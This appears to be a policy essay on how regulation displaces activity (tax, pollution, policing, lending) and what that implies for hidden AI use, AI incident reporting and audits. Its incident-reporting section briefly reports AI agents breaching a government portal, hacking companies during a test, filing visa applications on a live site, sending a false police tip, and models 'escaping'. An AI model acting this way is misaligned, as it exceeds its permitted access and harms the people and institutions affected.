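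The evidence on water is also fragile. Three earlier studies found no sign that the Clean Air Act pushed pollution into water or land. Gibson argues that two of them missed the effect because they treated every plant in a county as regulated, when states left most plants alone. But Gibson's own result depends on how close a plant must be to a monitor that recorded a violation to count as regulated. With a cut-off of 1.07 kilometres, the rise in water pollution is statistically significant. Moving the cut-off by 100 metres in either direction shrinks the estimated rise to 65% or 46%, and neither is statistically significant. One check supports Gibson's result, because plants that were close to such a monitor but released nothing into the air, and so had nothing to cut, showed no clear rise in water pollution.

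Gibson also looked at companies with several plants. When a state regulated one plant, the company's plants in counties that met the limits released about 13% more particles into the air. The average company with a regulated plant had 1.4 of them and 21 others that could take up the slack:

- Fall at regulated plants: 1.4 × 38% × 8,970 pounds = 4,772 pounds
- Rise at other plants: 21 × 13% × 1.4 × 717 pounds = 2,740 pounds

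Dividing the second figure by the first gives an offset rate of 57%. The published version, Gibson (2019), lowers the 13% to 11%, which would reduce the offset rate to about 49% if nothing else changed. Both rates are imprecise, because the margin of error on the 13% alone means the offset rate could be anywhere from about 13% to about 100%.

Soliman's *Intrafirm Leakage* found a larger shift under the Act's ozone rules. Companies polluted more at their unregulated plants and moved some plants out of regulated areas, which together fully offset the reductions at regulated plants.

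An offset rate of 100% by weight can still leave people better off. The extra particles in Gibson's study went to counties with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many residents. If a pound of particles does more damage where the air is already dirty, moving it to a cleaner county reduces harm.

### Risky loans outside the banks

Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt. In 2013, American bank regulators issued guidance to discourage banks from making the riskiest of these loans. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared how different kinds of lenders responded. The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified it. Some of the lending then moved to non-banks, such as investment funds, which the guidance did not cover.

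The researchers did not find that non-banks had laxer lending standards than banks. However, non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that banks cut their leveraged lending by $10 billion and non-banks increase theirs by $8 billion, funding $5 billion of that with loans from the same banks. The offset rate by volume is 80%. The banks now have $5 billion at stake, down from $10 billion, and that $5 billion is somewhat safer because the non-banks' own $3 billion absorbs the first losses. A supervisor who looked only at the banks' leveraged loans would see exposure fall by the full $10 billion.

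Even real lending volumes would not give an offset rate for harm. The regulators were trying to prevent losses that spread through the financial system, and these depend on both the number of bad loans and who can absorb them.

### Crime around the corner

Police often concentrate on the few streets with the most crime. Critics object that offenders will move to nearby streets, and researchers have tested this many times.

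The usual method is to draw a ring around the target area and compare both with a similar area elsewhere. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, measured the change with the ratio

(a × d) / (b × c)

where a and b are the numbers of crimes in an area before and after the police step in, and c and d are the same counts for the comparison area. A ratio above 1 means that crime fell relative to the comparison area. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 70 in the target area and from 100 to 95 in the ring, and stay at 100 in the comparison area. The ratio is 1.43 for the target area and 1.05 for the ring. Displacement would have pushed the ring's ratio below 1. Here the ring has 5 fewer crimes and the target area has 30 fewer, so the offset rate is negative, at −17%.

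Bowers and colleagues combined 16 studies of focused policing. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. It also fell on average in the surrounding areas, but that change was not statistically significant. Criminologists call a fall in crime outside the target area a diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders hear about a crackdown without knowing where it ends, so they avoid more streets than the police are watching.

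An earlier review, Guerette and Bowers's (2009) *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, covered measures that make crime harder to commit, such as better locks, cameras and street closures. It included 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement, with 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and its opposite in 27%. The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it is not an offset rate. But 13 of the studies had enough data to compare changes in the target area with changes nearby. Where crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the fall in the target area, which puts the typical offset rate below 100%.

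A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in a 2018 report edited by David Weisburd and Malay Majmundar. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote its conclusion that policing crime hot spots reduces crime "without simply displacing" it, and that nearby areas tend to benefit too.

These studies could still miss a good deal of displacement. If 30 crimes move from a small target area into a surrounding ring that already has 600, crime in the ring rises by only 5%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Finding no significant change in the ring is therefore weak evidence that no crime moved. The combined results are stronger evidence, because they lean towards a fall in crime in the rings.

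Bogotá carried out a much larger test in 2016, described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. They found that the extra patrols and services had modest effects on the streets that received them, and that in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. The city had expected those neighbouring streets to benefit, as the earlier research suggested they would.

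In a 2019 version of the study, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%. Property crime moved most easily. Murders and rapes may have fallen by about 5% across the city, but the evidence was only suggestive. The direct effects were too imprecise to give an exact offset rate, because a small error in the fall on the target streets would change the rate a great deal. A result from one city does not overturn dozens of studies, but this one is hard to dismiss because the study used random assignment and covered many streets.

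### Random workplace inspections

Critics of workplace safety inspections fear a different side effect, that the cost of safety will destroy jobs. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could test this in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* because California's safety regulator inspects some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected.

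Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence of lost jobs, lower sales or more business failures.

Job losses caused by regulation are a different harm from injuries, not injuries moved elsewhere. An employer could also cut its injury rate by hiring a contractor for its most dangerous work, because injuries to the contractor's workers would be counted elsewhere. The steady employment figures make it unlikely that many employers did this on a large scale, but the comparison does not show how many injuries moved.

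### The results side by side

| Field | What the authorities watched | What they did not watch, or watched less | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tax in Ecuador | Revenue | Costs | 96% |
| US particle pollution, within a plant | Releases into the air | Releases into water | About 46% by weight in the illustration above; fragile evidence |
| US particle pollution, within a company | Plants near an offending monitor | The company's plants in cleaner counties | 57%, or about 49% with the later estimate |
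| US ozone rules, within a company | Regulated plants | Unregulated plants and new locations | 100% |
| US leveraged loans | Large banks | Non-banks | Unknown; some lending moved |
| Focused policing and crime prevention (reviews) | Target areas | Surrounding areas | Usually below 100%, and sometimes negative |
| Policing and city services in Bogotá | Target streets | Neighbouring streets | Apparently high for property crime, but imprecise |
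| Workplace inspections in California | Injuries at inspected workplaces | Jobs and sales | No losses detected; injuries elsewhere unknown |

These rates measure different things, including dollars, pounds of particles and numbers of crimes, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come from an uneven selection of cases, because economists have more reason to look for displacement where they already suspect it.

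### What separates high from low offset

The difficulty of switching explains some of the pattern. An Ecuadorian company could eliminate most of its tax bill by entering a number in another box on the tax form. A company with 20 other plants can shift some production to them, but that takes more effort. An employer that has fitted a guard to a dangerous machine gains nothing by removing the guard from another machine.

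Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. A thief deterred by a patrol still wants money and may steal on another street, while a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen anywhere else. Companies always want to pay less tax. In Ecuador, they seem to have been aiming for a particular level of taxable profit, and when the tax authority corrected their revenue, they restored that level in another way.

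Switching also has to be safe for those who do it, which depends on whether anyone can verify what happens in the area they switch to. Ecuador's tax authority could see the higher costs on the amended returns but lacked the resources to disprove them. The plants in Gibson's study reported their own releases into water, and weaker rules covered many of the chemicals involved. In both cases the information existed but did not lead to enforcement.

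Uncertainty about where the checks end can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Offenders who overestimate how far a crackdown reaches will stay away from streets that nobody is patrolling. But Ecuador's first round of notices left out how much revenue the authority had found, and companies that corrected their revenue added only 36 cents for each dollar of the gap, compared with 93 cents when they knew the figure. They apparently underestimated what the authority knew. A vague warning therefore helps only if people think the authority knows more than it does.

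Even when an activity moves in full, some of its harm may not move with it. Non-banks seem to have lent about as carefully as banks did, and the particles went to places with fewer people. Concealment could also make an activity more harmful, as it might with the doctor's chatbot.

### Where AI falls

AI deployments differ so much on these points that no single offset rate could describe them all. The hospital's operating-room scheduler resembles the machinery in a Californian workplace. It needs live data on bookings, staff and rooms, so nobody can replace it with a phone app. If the committee demands better testing, the vendor may do it or lose the contract, but hospital staff are unlikely to start using another scheduler in secret.

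The doctor's chatbot is more like Ecuador's administrative costs, because a private phone is easy to switch to and hard for the hospital to check. The doctor also knows exactly where the monitoring ends, and so lacks the uncertainty that keeps burglars away from unpatrolled streets.

However, the doctor's motive is easier to satisfy than a company's wish to pay less tax. The doctor needs each patient letter only once, and a good approved tool can write it. A doctor who learns to check the approved tool's answers may also start checking those of the private chatbot, which is outside the review, and that would make the offset rate negative. This is a guess by analogy with policing, and nobody has measured it.

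A developer that agrees to a limit on perplexity has a lasting motive to switch to reinforcement learning, which other companies cannot easily inspect. Switching takes computing power and research, so the developer is more like a company with many plants than a tax filer.

An employer that wrongly decides its hiring software is exempt from New York's law resembles the Ecuadorian companies that ignored their notices, because in both cases the harm is neither reduced nor moved. If most failures of AI oversight are of this kind, a low offset rate would not be reassuring, because when a review doesn't reduce harm, there is no reduction to offset.

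No AI study has yet measured harm on both sides of a review. The pollution research also suggests that comparing a reviewed group with an unreviewed one gives the wrong answer if risk moves from the first to the second. Suppose a hospital introduces a review in half of its departments, and hidden AI use there rises from 30% to 40% of staff. In the other half, which is the same size, it rises from 30% to 34%, but only because doctors in the reviewed departments ask colleagues there to run their queries. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives 6 points of displacement, but the review caused both rises, so the correct figure is their sum, 14 points. The hospital could reduce this problem by choosing comparison departments at another site, where doctors are less likely to know those in the reviewed departments.

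## Making it easier to bring AI use under review

In the choice model, the doctor hides the chatbot because a review would be a greater burden than the risk of getting caught. The hospital can respond by catching more people or by making the official route easier. But with an easier route, the hospital learns less about each system if the review is quick, and an amnesty forgives people who broke the rules.

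### Approved tools that can compete

If the hospital has already approved a chatbot, a doctor can use it without applying for anything. The doctor may choose it even if it isn't as good as a private chatbot. In the worked example, a private chatbot worth 5 has a payoff of only 3 after the expected penalty, so the doctor will prefer an approved tool worth more than 3. But on a personal phone that the hospital cannot check, the expected penalty is close to zero, so the approved tool has to be about as good as the private one.

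In the BlackFog survey, 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company offered no approved option, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). This attitude does not show that they would stop using unapproved tools if they got an approved one. In the same survey, 60% agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines.

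Speed was also the most common reason experienced staff gave for using unapproved AI tools in a survey of American health workers for Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical AI. Of those who had used such tools, 42% did so for faster workflows, 29% out of curiosity and 23% because the tools worked better than approved ones. A hospital that buys an excellent model but makes it slow to access may still lose many of these users to unapproved tools.

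Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* (2026) provides some of the best before-and-after figures. The security company tracked AI use at some of its healthcare customers between December 2024 and December 2025, as they moved staff towards employer-managed tools.

| Accounts that healthcare AI users had | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 82% | 32% |
| Employer-managed only | 12% | 56% |
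| Both | 5% | 10% |

The word "only" is an inference from the numbers. The rows add up to nearly 100% and fit the totals IT Brief New Zealand reported from the same research, in which 43% of workers still used personal accounts at the end and 67% used managed ones.

This is a large change in a single year, but Netskope had no comparison group, so approved tools may not explain all of it. Many of the organisations also blocked particular AI applications or stopped staff from uploading sensitive data. A doctor who moved from a hospital computer to a private phone would no longer have been counted. The shares also don't reflect growth in AI use. If the number of users doubled, the share with a personal account could fall from 87% to 43% while the number of people with one stayed almost the same.

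Aona, which sells software for controlling workplace AI, reports an even larger drop at one customer, where prompts to unapproved tools fell by 92.8% in the 30 days after the controls were switched on. However, the customer blocked unwanted platforms at the same time, so we can't tell from this case what a good approved tool achieves without a block.

Approved tools can fail to bring AI use under review in several ways. A growing group of people use both private and managed accounts, which Netskope takes as a sign that managed tools still lack the convenience or features people expect. If doctors keep a private account for questions they don't want the hospital to log, the most sensitive use may be the last to move to the managed one. In the BlackFog survey, 34% of respondents used free versions of company-approved tools. An employee may see ChatGPT on the approved list and log in to a free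 account, which the employer's contract does not cover.

Staff can also bring careless habits to an approved tool. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that Netskope's customers recorded an average of 223 incidents a month in which someone sent sensitive data to an AI application. The number had more than doubled in a year, even though staff relied less on personal accounts. Heavier use and better monitoring would also raise the count, so the increase doesn't prove that people became more careless. But buying a licence does not stop staff from entering the wrong data or trusting a wrong answer.

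### Shorter reviews for smaller risks

No hospital can approve a tool in advance for every purpose, so some staff will still have to apply for approval, and a slow answer may be useless to them. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Before 'Shadow AI' becomes the next Shadow IT* (2026), an opinion article, describes a hypothetical resident who suspects that patients have waited longer for antibiotics since her hospital redesigned its triage. An official data request would take weeks, and staffing might change again before she got the results, so she exports a dataset and improvises with AI.

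Medical devices, including those that use AI, already go through a tiered review with published time limits. The Food and Drug Administration exempts most of the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. It aims to decide on nearly all standard applications for moderate-risk devices within 90 days, and allows itself at least 180 days for the riskiest. It doesn't count the time a company takes to answer its questions, so an applicant may wait much longer than 90 days. A hospital that promised its staff a decision in five days could also keep them waiting much longer if it sent every application back with a question just before the deadline.

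Hospitals can also save applicants work by adding AI questions to a process that staff already use. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, has built AI checkpoints into its ordinary IT intake, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of 'shadow AI'*. The health system still evaluates each tool locally and assesses it for bias.

American rules on research with human participants are another useful precedent. One experienced reviewer can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full committee can reject it. If a hospital copied this rule for AI, refusal on the short track would be less likely, but the hospital could still refuse.

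Reviewing in proportion to risk has limited use here, though, because it gives the lightest review to harmless uses, and the hidden uses in the worked example are dangerous. A doctor who asks a private chatbot for diagnoses would still face the full review without the evidence to pass it.

The hospital could help by producing the evidence itself. In the choice model, an application for an illegible use cost 6 in total: 3 to prepare, plus a 60% chance of losing a use worth 5. The owner would apply only if the total fell below 2, the expected penalty for hiding. Suppose the hospital's staff run the test queries and ask the chatbot's maker what it does with patient data, which cuts the doctor's own work to 0.5. The total cost is now

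0.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.5

and the doctor keeps hiding. If the chance of refusal also falls to 20%, the cost drops to 1.5 and the doctor applies. Help with paperwork may therefore achieve little unless applicants also expect a usable answer. Reviewers can refuse fewer applications without approving everything as it stands, for example by allowing the chatbot only for questions that contain no identifying details.

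A light review that covers every use can also reduce harm more than a strict one that covers only the easily assessed uses. In the worked example, the strict review cut total harm by only 14%. A lighter review would match that if the owners of all 100 uses accepted it and it removed 14% of the harm from each.

### Systems dressed up for the fast track

A short form for small uses gives people a reason to describe a risky use as a small one, much as a New York employer can describe a hiring score as a minor factor. An honest description can also become inaccurate as staff find new uses for an approved tool. *From "Shadow AI" to Structured Risk Governance*, an opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, calls this "operational drift".

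Reviewers can catch both problems by going back to some of the approved uses later and comparing them with their forms. How many they need to check depends on the cost of the full review. Suppose the short form costs 1, and a doctor whose use belongs in the full review fills it in anyway. If the hospital later checks a share s of short-form approvals, and fines anyone who lied the usual 20, the doctor's payoff is

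5 − 1 − 20s

Without checks, lying on the form gives the doctor a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for hiding the AI use and −1 for the full review, after subtracting 6 for the review itself. Once the hospital checks more than 5% of approvals, lying becomes worse for the doctor than hiding, so the doctor goes back to hiding and the hospital loses even the inaccurate entry on its list.

Suppose instead that the hospital has cut the cost of a full review to 1.5, as in the example above. An honest application now has a payoff of 3.5, and checking just over 2.5% of short-form approvals makes it the best choice. Spot checks and help with the full review thus work better together than either does alone. (The fine should apply only to people who lied. Someone whose use has drifted could simply apply again.)

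### How American aviation protects people who report

A simpler application is little help to people who fear it will expose what they have already done. American aviation has long addressed this problem with a voluntary reporting programme. The investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the programme, and it asked NASA to handle the reports because pilots would be reluctant to confess to their regulator.

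FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report of a hazard or mistake.
2. NASA screens it for crimes and accidents. It passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the sender and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes any details that could identify the people involved.
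4. NASA warns the FAA about urgent hazards and publishes what it learns.

The FAA cannot use these reports as evidence against anyone, apart from those about crimes and accidents. If it learns about a violation in another way, it can still put the violation on record. But it will not fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
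- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, describes using the system as a private pilot. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's instruction, and Accascina heard "remain clear" as permission to enter a restricted area and flew through its corner. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision in busier airspace.

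Filing a report takes a pilot a few minutes and removes the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway. AOPA confirms that pilots often file for this reason. The protection covers only the person named on the form. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that a captain's report does not protect the first officer, who has to send a separate one.

Boldmethod, a pilot-training company, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports. This shows that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the system, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

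### An amnesty for hidden AI use

Critics object that amnesties reward past carelessness and are unfair to people who followed the rules and did without a useful tool. The FAA's conditions on time and conduct limit the first problem. A hospital could not copy all of these conditions. Doctors rarely use private chatbots by accident, so an amnesty for inadvertent violations would exclude most shadow AI.

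The hospital could instead protect anyone who declares an existing use by a fixed date. It could exclude people who have harmed a patient, sold data, or carried on after a reviewer refused permission. Without a deadline, the doctor could keep hiding the use until discovery looked likely. Announcing a new amnesty every year would create the same problem, since staff could always wait for the next one.

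The hospital should waive the penalty but still review the chatbot, to be fair to the doctors who obeyed the rule. A declared chatbot would have to meet the same standard as any other, and if it passed, the colleagues who had waited could use it too. Cedars-Sinai's registry includes AI tools that staff adopted before its policy existed, so that the health system can monitor them. Staff who adopted a tool before there was a rule against it don't need an amnesty, but they should know that declaring it will not get them into trouble.

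### Protection for AI companies that report incidents

AI companies have similar reasons to stay quiet when a model does something it should not. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked.

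A frank incident report describes which safeguards failed and what the engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details can help prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. New York employers with bad audit results have the same reason to stay silent.

The US government has used both a requirement and voluntary guidance to get AI developers to report incidents. In October 2026, after an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live government website during a test, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies they must disclose such incidents. Its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key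 Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that asks developers to notify the government.

By 12 November the task force was discussing how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes a discussion, not a new legal protection. A post by the software company Emergent claims that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, but the Reuters account does not support that. An existing law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

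More detailed proposals have come from Congress and industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would require developers of designated models to report dangerous behaviour within seven days. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes an incident reporting programme proposed for the Defense Department. In August, companies including Cisco, NVIDIA and Hugging Face drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to ASRS.

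| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals | NASA | No use of the report as evidence, and no fine or suspension | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, recent violations and late reports |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (draft) | Developers of designated models | The Commerce Department | No use of the report in lawsuits or enforcement against the developer | Evidence from other sources |
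| Defense Department programme (draft) | Military and civilian staff, and contractors | The Defense Department | No adverse contract action based on the report alone | Any additional reason to act |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | An exchange that members help to govern | Confidentiality | No legal immunity |

Like ASRS, the draft Act keeps the report out of court, but it does not waive the penalty for the incident itself. It shields only the report and material that exists solely to prepare it, so a plaintiff could still use ordinary engineering logs. These limits reduce the risk of rewarding carelessness, but they also give a company less reason to be frank. The protection applies to the developer, so an engineer who reveals a problem gains nothing directly from it.

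The bill's deadline also has a gap that the FAA's does not, because a company that rarely reads its logs could report very late and still meet it. A pilot's 10 days begin when the pilot knew or should have known about the violation, while a developer's seven days would begin only when it knows or reasonably believes that something has happened. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Hoefer reports that the company did not detect it until late September.

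SAFE would set tighter deadlines for its members, who would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. He also worries that the lessons could stay within a closed group of members, whereas any pilot can read NASA's database.

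Adding legal protection may be harder than adding a neutral host. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends pilot schemes with safe harbours for companies that report early and frankly. But Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which models escaped.

Flores also identifies a deeper difference between the two industries, which is that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, while the public often learns about an AI incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. Pilots file reports partly because the FAA may already know. In the choice model, waiving a penalty of 20 is worth 2 to a company with a 10% chance of discovery, but only 0.2 to one with a 1% chance, which may not cover the cost of writing the report.

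## Checks that reach undeclared systems

An easier review and an amnesty both make declaring a system less of a burden. Neither does much to persuade an owner who expects never to get caught, so the hospital also has to raise p, the chance that someone finds a hidden use. Regulators who tried to tighten their checks on polluters first had to deal with existing readings they could not trust.

### Auditors who do not depend on their clients

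Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid them, on average, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

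- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59% of the plants above the limit.

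The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately from the other changes.

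Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were those furthest above those limits. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% above it.

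A body that reviews AI systems could copy much of this. New York City lets employers hire their own bias auditors, and the State Comptroller's staff found potential problems that the city had missed. Assigning auditors at random would be harder at a company like Anthropic, because an outside evaluator needs time to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's business.

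The reform could improve only the audits that plants filed, and it did not clearly change how many filed one. About 30% did not file in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or were not really subject to the rule, and non-filers usually claimed to be exempt. Pollution fell across filers and non-filers together, but the fall was smaller and not statistically significant among filers alone. The researchers take this as a sign that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system.

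### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

The regulator could also send its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run alongside the audit trial, that doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Officials were already concentrating on the plants they thought were dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The economists used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In its simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. But the officials' information was poor, and better monitoring would have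 reduced pollution further.

Random checks can be a poor main remedy for hidden AI because they find few dangerous uses when those uses are rare. If 5 of a hospital's 100 hidden uses are dangerous, ten random checks will find an average of 0.5 dangerous uses, while ten checks prompted by tips that are right a quarter of the time will find an average of 2.5. Random checks are useful for estimating how much the hospital is missing. Tips can't provide that estimate because they come from places where somebody was already suspicious.

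Gujarat's officials also began with a list of factories, and a factory is hard to hide. Someone reviewing AI systems often has no such list, and may not know which departments or companies to suspect of having undeclared systems.

### Automatic monitors in China

China suspected local officials of tampering with air quality readings, so it installed monitors that report automatically, to remove officials from the measurement altogether. Cities switched on different dates, so *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) could compare readings just before and just after each switch. There was no reason for the air quality itself to change suddenly on those dates.

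Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33, so the problem was probably widespread. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the earlier readings had apparently led them to take fewer precautions than they would have wanted.

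The gain may be vulnerable to a new kind of collusion. A later reform transferred control of monitoring stations from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firm that ran their stations. After those purchases, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement against nearby polluters. Cleaner air could also explain both falls, but not why local governments bought more from the firms.

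For AI, the nearest equivalent is a log that the system writes automatically and sends straight to the reviewer. The hospital's scheduler could record every change it makes to an operating list, so the committee would not have to rely on the vendor's account. But a log, like an air monitor, works only where somebody has installed it.

### Compulsory declarations of "none"

New York City could end the null compliance around its hiring law by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a declaration, even if it has nothing to declare. Failing to file would then be a breach that anyone could see without visiting the employer.

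Some employers in New York misunderstood which tools the law covers, and they would make the same mistake on a declaration form that asked, "Do you use a covered tool?" It would be better to ask for facts, such as whether any software scores or ranks applicants, who sees the score, and what happens to applicants who score badly. The city could then decide for itself whether the law applied.

The city would also have to check some of the answers. Wright and colleagues found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York. Imagine that all 253 declare that they have no covered tool, and the city inspects 50 of them at random. If 10 of those 50 declarations are false, the best estimate is that 20% of all the declarations are false, or about 51 employers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34% (25 to 85 employers). This estimate is imprecise, but it is far more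 than anyone knows now.

The city could inspect 50 silent employers today and get a similar estimate. With a declaration, a named person has also made a specific statement and can no longer claim not to have heard of the law. In the choice model, an employer can currently hide a tool by doing nothing, but with a declaration it would have to lie, which most people find harder and courts punish more readily.

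The hospital could do the same by asking all staff once a year whether they use any AI that is not on the approved list. But if admitting it led straight to a penalty, staff would mainly learn to answer "no", so the question would work best alongside an amnesty.

### What vendors know

If the city required vendors of hiring software to list their New York customers, it could compare the list with employers' declarations and question any employer that had bought a scoring tool but declared "none". The city would no longer have to depend on applicants' complaints.

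Ecuador's tax authority used the same idea when it compared companies' declared revenue with reports from their customers. Companies that responded then declared higher costs, which the authority could not verify. An employer in New York could similarly admit to having the software but claim that the score carries little weight. The vendor's records might help too, for instance if they show that managers never open applications from people who score below 50.

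Vendor duties are less effective when a product has many uses. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily tell that one of its millions of personal accounts belongs to a doctor, and finding out would mean reading private conversations. An employer that builds its own tool from an open-weight model has no vendor to report it. A government could go further and require registration to operate certain systems, as it does for cars, though car registration works partly because the police can see when a number plate is missing.

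### Rules for whole companies

Lawmakers have mostly debated whether to regulate AI models or their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a third option for the most advanced AI, regulating large developers as companies. The Carnegie Endowment published the proposal shortly after Ball joined the White House's technology office.

Such rules would close several of the loopholes described earlier, because a developer would still be covered if it kept its best model in-house, trained it with less than 10²⁶ operations, or made up for a limit on pretraining with more reinforcement learning. In Gibson's study of polluters, companies offset roughly half of their cuts at regulated plants by polluting more at their other plants. A regulator that monitored only the regulated plants would record about twice as large a cut as one that monitored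 the whole company.

The rules would still need a definition of "large", and firms can stay small on purpose, as some American companies did to avoid an audit of their financial controls. A small developer with efficient methods could also build a dangerous model without trying to avoid the rules. The rules also wouldn't affect the doctor's private chatbot, because they would cover the company that makes it and not the hospital where the doctor uses it.

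A rule can also cover a whole company and still require very little of it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. This criticism concerns frontier AI laws in general, but it would also apply to a company-level law that only required developers to publish their own plans.

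An article in Lawfare describes a stricter version, in which a self-regulatory organisation would set legally binding rules for all frontier developers. Members could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Executive branch officials are considering the idea. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or its rules to stifle companies, but the article argues that careful design can reduce both risks. China's experience with outsourced monitors suggests that the designers should pay particular attention to what else members buy from the people who check them.

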